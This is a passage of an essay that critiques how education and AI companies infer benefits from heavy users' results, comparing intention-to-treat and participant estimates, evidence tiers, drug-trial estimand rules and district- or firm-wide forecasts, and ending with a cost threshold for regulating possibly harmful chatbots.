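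Individual motivation probably explains only part of the variation in minutes, because teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of it. Many heavy users must have been in classes where the teacher set time aside. But a teacher who does that may also teach mathematics better.

The unit also makes the effect look larger. The 0.26 is in standard deviations of *growth* among students who started with the same score, and the spread in growth is narrower than the spread in scores. If it is half as wide, 0.26 SD of growth is only 0.13 SD of scores. Holt therefore probably overstates the effect by describing it as several months of extra schooling.

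Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) describes the first year's results as "only weak causal evidence". The new analysis compared 102,446 students with themselves a year earlier, and each extra hour of practice was associated with 0.018 SD more growth. Khan Academy projected a gain of 0.33 SD for a student who added 18 hours, but fewer than 1% of students added that much. The average student added 1.1 hours, which corresponds to 0.02 SD at the same rate. Khan Academy wrote in a blog post about the analysis that the growth "is not a special student effect", but a new interest in mathematics could still explain both the extra practice and the growth.

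A company can choose the most favourable estimand even when a trial is randomised. Writing about the Khanmigo trial in 2026, Khan said he wanted to "anchor on" the 0.14 SD effect for participants, and that the intention-to-treat estimates of 0.06 SD for both years and 0.08 SD for the second year understate the result. But a district decides whether to assign students to the programme, and the intention-to-treat estimates don't understate the effect of doing so.

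### The "sweet spot" and the experienced user

Macmillan Learning's *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success* advises that college students should use the company's AI tutor on 25% to 75% of their homework questions. The advice comes from 1,231 students who chose how much to use it in 2024–25:

| Share of questions on which students wrote to the tutor | Exam average, compared with students who never wrote | Standard error |
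|---|---|---|
| 1–24% | +3.6 points | 1.2 |
| 25–49% | +5.4 points | 1.4 |
| 50–74% | +5.5 points | 1.3 |
| 75–100% | +1.7 points | 1.8 |

The edges of the "sweet spot" are uncertain. Allowing for the shared comparison group, the rise of 1.9 points at the lower edge is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The fall of 3.8 points at the upper edge is about 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline statistically significant.

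Even a real fall in exam scores among the heaviest users would not show that they should cut back. Students who ask for help with almost every question may be lost, while those who ask about half may be diligent. Nobody can see how the same student would have scored with a different amount of tutoring, because each student has only one exam average. Macmillan Learning nevertheless says that students served as their "own counterfactual", because each could type messages on some assignments and click ready-made prompts on others. It also adjusts for students' grades on homework done with the tutor, which the tutor may have raised. Macmillan Learning acknowledges the lack of random assignment and says that it has planned an experiment.

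Anthropic found that longer-standing users have more successful conversations with Claude, but this finding was presented to the public as a stronger claim. In Axios' *America's next class war* (2026), the company's economist Peter McCrory says the analysis shows that "you can develop skills" for getting more out of a model. That may well be true, but the report lists learning as one possible explanation, alongside dropout and differences between early and late adopters.

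Time since sign-up is also a poor measure of dose. Someone who opened an account a year ago and has used it twice counts as experienced, while someone who has used it all day for five months does not. Anthropic could test McCrory's claim better by following everyone who signs up in a given month, including those who quit. To find out whether people can learn the skills, it could offer training to a random half of new users.

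OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) extends the heavy-user argument to whole companies. In June 2026 the top tenth of business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (small units of text) per active user as typical customers, and OpenAI urges managers to close the gap. But tokens measure the dose, and the article doesn't compare what the two groups achieved with them. A comparison would also have to account for selection between companies. Among US public companies, those that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had more assets, more employees and higher research spending than those that didn't.

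Each claim can be rewritten so that it goes no further than its evidence:

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Grimaldi and colleagues: practising 30 minutes a week raises growth by 0.26 SD | The 4.7% of students who practised this much grew more in mathematics than light users did, and their lead in reading was smaller. |
| Khan Academy: growth with extra use is not a special student effect | Students tended to grow more in years when they practised more. Other things may have changed in those years. |
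| Khan: the result to anchor on is 0.14 SD | Assigning remedial students to the programme raised scores by about 0.08 SD in the second year. The effect on participants was about 0.14 SD if those who left the classes stopped benefiting. |
| Macmillan Learning: 25–75% of questions is ideal | Students who chose this range had higher exam averages than non-users with similar records. |
| Axios, quoting McCrory: people can learn to get more out of AI | People who signed up at least six months ago and still use Claude have more conversations that Claude rates as successful. |
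| OpenAI: benefits scale with depth of use | Workers who use more credits report saving more time. |

### What official standards ask

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main US federal law on schools, defines four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 requires a randomized experiment, and Tier 2 requires a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without random assignment. Tier 3 accepts a correlational study with statistical controls for selection, and Tier 4 requires only a well-founded reason to expect a benefit.

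Companies can disagree about which tier a study belongs in. Macmillan Learning claims Tier 2 for its study of students who chose how much to use its tool. Grimaldi puts a similar Khan Academy study in Tier 3. That study compared students who practised for 30 minutes a week with those who practised less. Tier 3 seems right for Macmillan's exam results too, since statistical controls are their only protection against selection bias.

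Holt objects that the federal rules set a minimum number of students for a study but not the share of the student body they must represent. A program can therefore qualify on results from the 5% who use it heavily. The tiers also grade a study's design, not the claim a company makes from it. A randomized trial can meet the Tier 1 standard even if the company advertises only the effect on participants.

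Drug regulators deal with this problem more directly. ICH, the international body that harmonizes rules for drug trials, addresses it in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1). According to a summary from ECRIN, a European clinical research network, researchers must specify the treatment, population, outcome and summary measure. Before the trial, they must also specify the main method of estimation and at least one sensitivity analysis.

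The addendum also requires a plan for "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists at all. Bornkamp and colleagues list its five strategies. For a student who stops using an AI tutor halfway through the year, they would work like this:

| Strategy | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Counts the student's final score anyway, as the ITT does |
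| Composite | Makes stopping part of the outcome, for example by counting it as a failure |
| While on treatment | Uses the student's results only up to the day they stopped |
| Hypothetical | Estimates the score the student would have had if they had continued |
| Principal stratum | Estimates the effect only for students who would continue if given the tutor |

A company that chose its strategy in advance could not switch its headline result from the ITT to the effect on participants after seeing both. Which strategy to choose is still contentious. In *Statistics in Medicine*, Fleming (2025) regrets that many trials influenced by the addendum now plan to use the last three strategies for their main outcomes. His objection is that these strategies rely on what happens after randomization. This concern applies strongly to AI trials, where people stop, switch chatbots and vary their hours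 far more freely than patients change how they take their pills. It seems safest to make the treatment-policy estimate the main result and report the others as additional answers to different questions.

### Forecasts for a whole district or firm

Suppose a district of 10,000 students gives everyone MAP Accelerator, and they use it as students did in 2020–21. Applying 0.26 SD to everyone predicts that the median student's growth will rise from the 50th percentile to the 60th. But only about 470 students would reach 30 minutes a week, and another 890 would practise for 15 to 29. Even if both published estimates are entirely causal, and lighter use does nothing, the average gain is

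(0.047 × 0.26) + (0.089 × 0.15) = 0.026 SD

This would take the median student to the 51st percentile. The forecast is ten times smaller simply because it counts everyone.

A district-wide forecast from the Tennessee trial has to be scaled down in the same way. If a fifth of the district's students are in remedial classes and only they get the programme, the second year's ITT implies an average gain of 0.2 × 0.084 = 0.017 SD across the district. The trial's margin of error puts the range at about zero to 0.034 SD. Applying the participants' 0.142 SD to every student would make the forecast more than eight times too high.

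OpenAI says that heavy users report saving more than 10 hours a week. A manager with 1,000 employees who expects that from everyone would forecast savings of at least 10,000 hours a week. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers online for *AI and Time at Work*. They found that 55% did not use AI regularly for work, 33% used it at least monthly and saved an hour or more a week, and 9% saved at least eight hours. This last group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

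If the firm resembles that survey, 90 employees might save 12 hours each and another 240 might save 3.5 hours each, for a total of 1,920 hours, or about 2 per employee. A technology firm could expect more, since 74% of workers in that industry reported saving at least an hour.

Even 1,920 hours overstates the effect of buying licences, because many employees already use AI without them. Suppose licences raise regular use from 45% to 65% of staff, each new user saves 2 hours a week, and existing users save no more than before. The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) would then be 0.4 hours per employee, or 400 hours a week across the firm's 1,000 employees, and the heavy-user forecast would be 25 times as large as that.

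### What can change at scale

An ITT estimate is a better basis for a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong when a system spreads. Pilots attract willing sites and give them extra help, so take-up often falls in wider use. The ITT then falls too, even if the system works just as well for those who use it. Some funders anticipate this. Holt describes a Texas initiative that gave grants only to districts with a plan for using a program as intended and tracking its use.

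Competition between users can remove a benefit entirely. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a researcher gives a random half of them an AI system that doubles their chances relative to the others. The users' chance of a job is 13.3% and the others' is 6.7%, so the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is 6.7 percentage points. If everyone gets the system, everyone's chance is 10%, the same as if no one had it. Researchers cannot detect this by randomizing individuals within one job market. They would have to randomize whole markets, just as they would have to randomize whole classes if teachers grade on a curve.

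Employers may also respond to widespread AI use by asking for more work. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expects more work, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Part of this gap could exist because demanding employers promote AI. But if widespread use does raise expectations, employees may keep the time they save in a small pilot but lose it in a full rollout.

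Estimates can also become outdated as products change. Khan says that Khan Academy has since rebuilt the classroom version so that Khanmigo is part of practice. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about the new version, both for the 0.14 SD result and for the low use of the tutor. Among companies using OpenAI's products, the heaviest users went from using 2.6 times as many tokens as typical companies to 8.3 times as many in five months, as agents took on longer tasks. An effect per token estimated in January may be weak evidence about the effect per token in June.

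### The same standard for harm

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, published a report headlined *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). The headline states an association. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, made the association sound like an effect of AI.

Suppose managers would work 9 hours 40 minutes a day without AI, and clerks work 8 hours. Only the managers use AI, and it shortens their day by 10 minutes, to 9 hours 30 minutes. AI users then work 90 minutes longer than non-users, although AI has reduced their hours.

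Anyone who dismisses this gap because busy people choose to use AI should be equally doubtful when heavy users report saving more time. Someone who rejects the companies' curves can't treat the link between time spent with chatbots and loneliness as proof of harm. Policies to prevent harm also need matching evidence, such as a trial of a daily limit among heavy users of a companion chatbot.

### Acting before the evidence is in

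Regulators sometimes have to act before such a trial exists. Hill thought the evidence required should depend on the consequences of being wrong. He wrote at the end of *The Environment and Disease* that slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence enough to replace a suspect oil in a workplace. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy.

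We can write his idea as a threshold. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H the harm that a measure would prevent if so, and C what the measure costs whether or not the harm is real. Acting is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ H

Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, which has a million users, may harm 2% of them by 1 SD and helps everyone else by 0.02 SD. A ban would deprive the users it helps of 19,600 SDs of well-being in total. Reminders to take a break might annoy users, lowering each one's well-being by 0.001 SD, but might also prevent half of the harm.

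| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented, if real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Ban | 19,600 | 20,000 | 98% |
| Ban, if the harm is ten times as severe | 19,600 | 200,000 | 10% |

Adding up standard deviations treats one person's large loss as equal to fifty people's tiny ones. Anyone who thinks the large loss matters more should accept lower thresholds.

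Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. If a chatbot makes people lonely for a few months, waiting a year for a trial means some people suffer distress that may pass. If it contributes to suicides, a later ban can't undo those deaths, whereas a regulator who acts early can lift the ban if it turns out to be unnecessary.

The main argument against acting early is that the formula will justify almost anything if H is large enough. Severe harms are easy to imagine, so the probability p has to come from evidence, and a dose-response curve may barely change it. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance of harm at 10%. A rising curve would appear 95% of the time if the harm were real and 90% of the time from selection alone. After seeing the curve, the regulator should raise the estimate only to 10.5%.

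Restrictions can also do irreversible harm, for instance if someone in crisis at night loses access to a chatbot that would have helped them. Users may move to systems with fewer safeguards, and a ban makes it harder to find out whether the chatbot does more good than harm.

These objections are strong against bans that rest on a dose-response curve alone, but much weaker against measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as break reminders. A regulator can require such measures because a chatbot *may* cause severe harm, without claiming that it does. If the company first introduces the reminders for a random half of its users, comparing the two halves will also show whether the reminders help.
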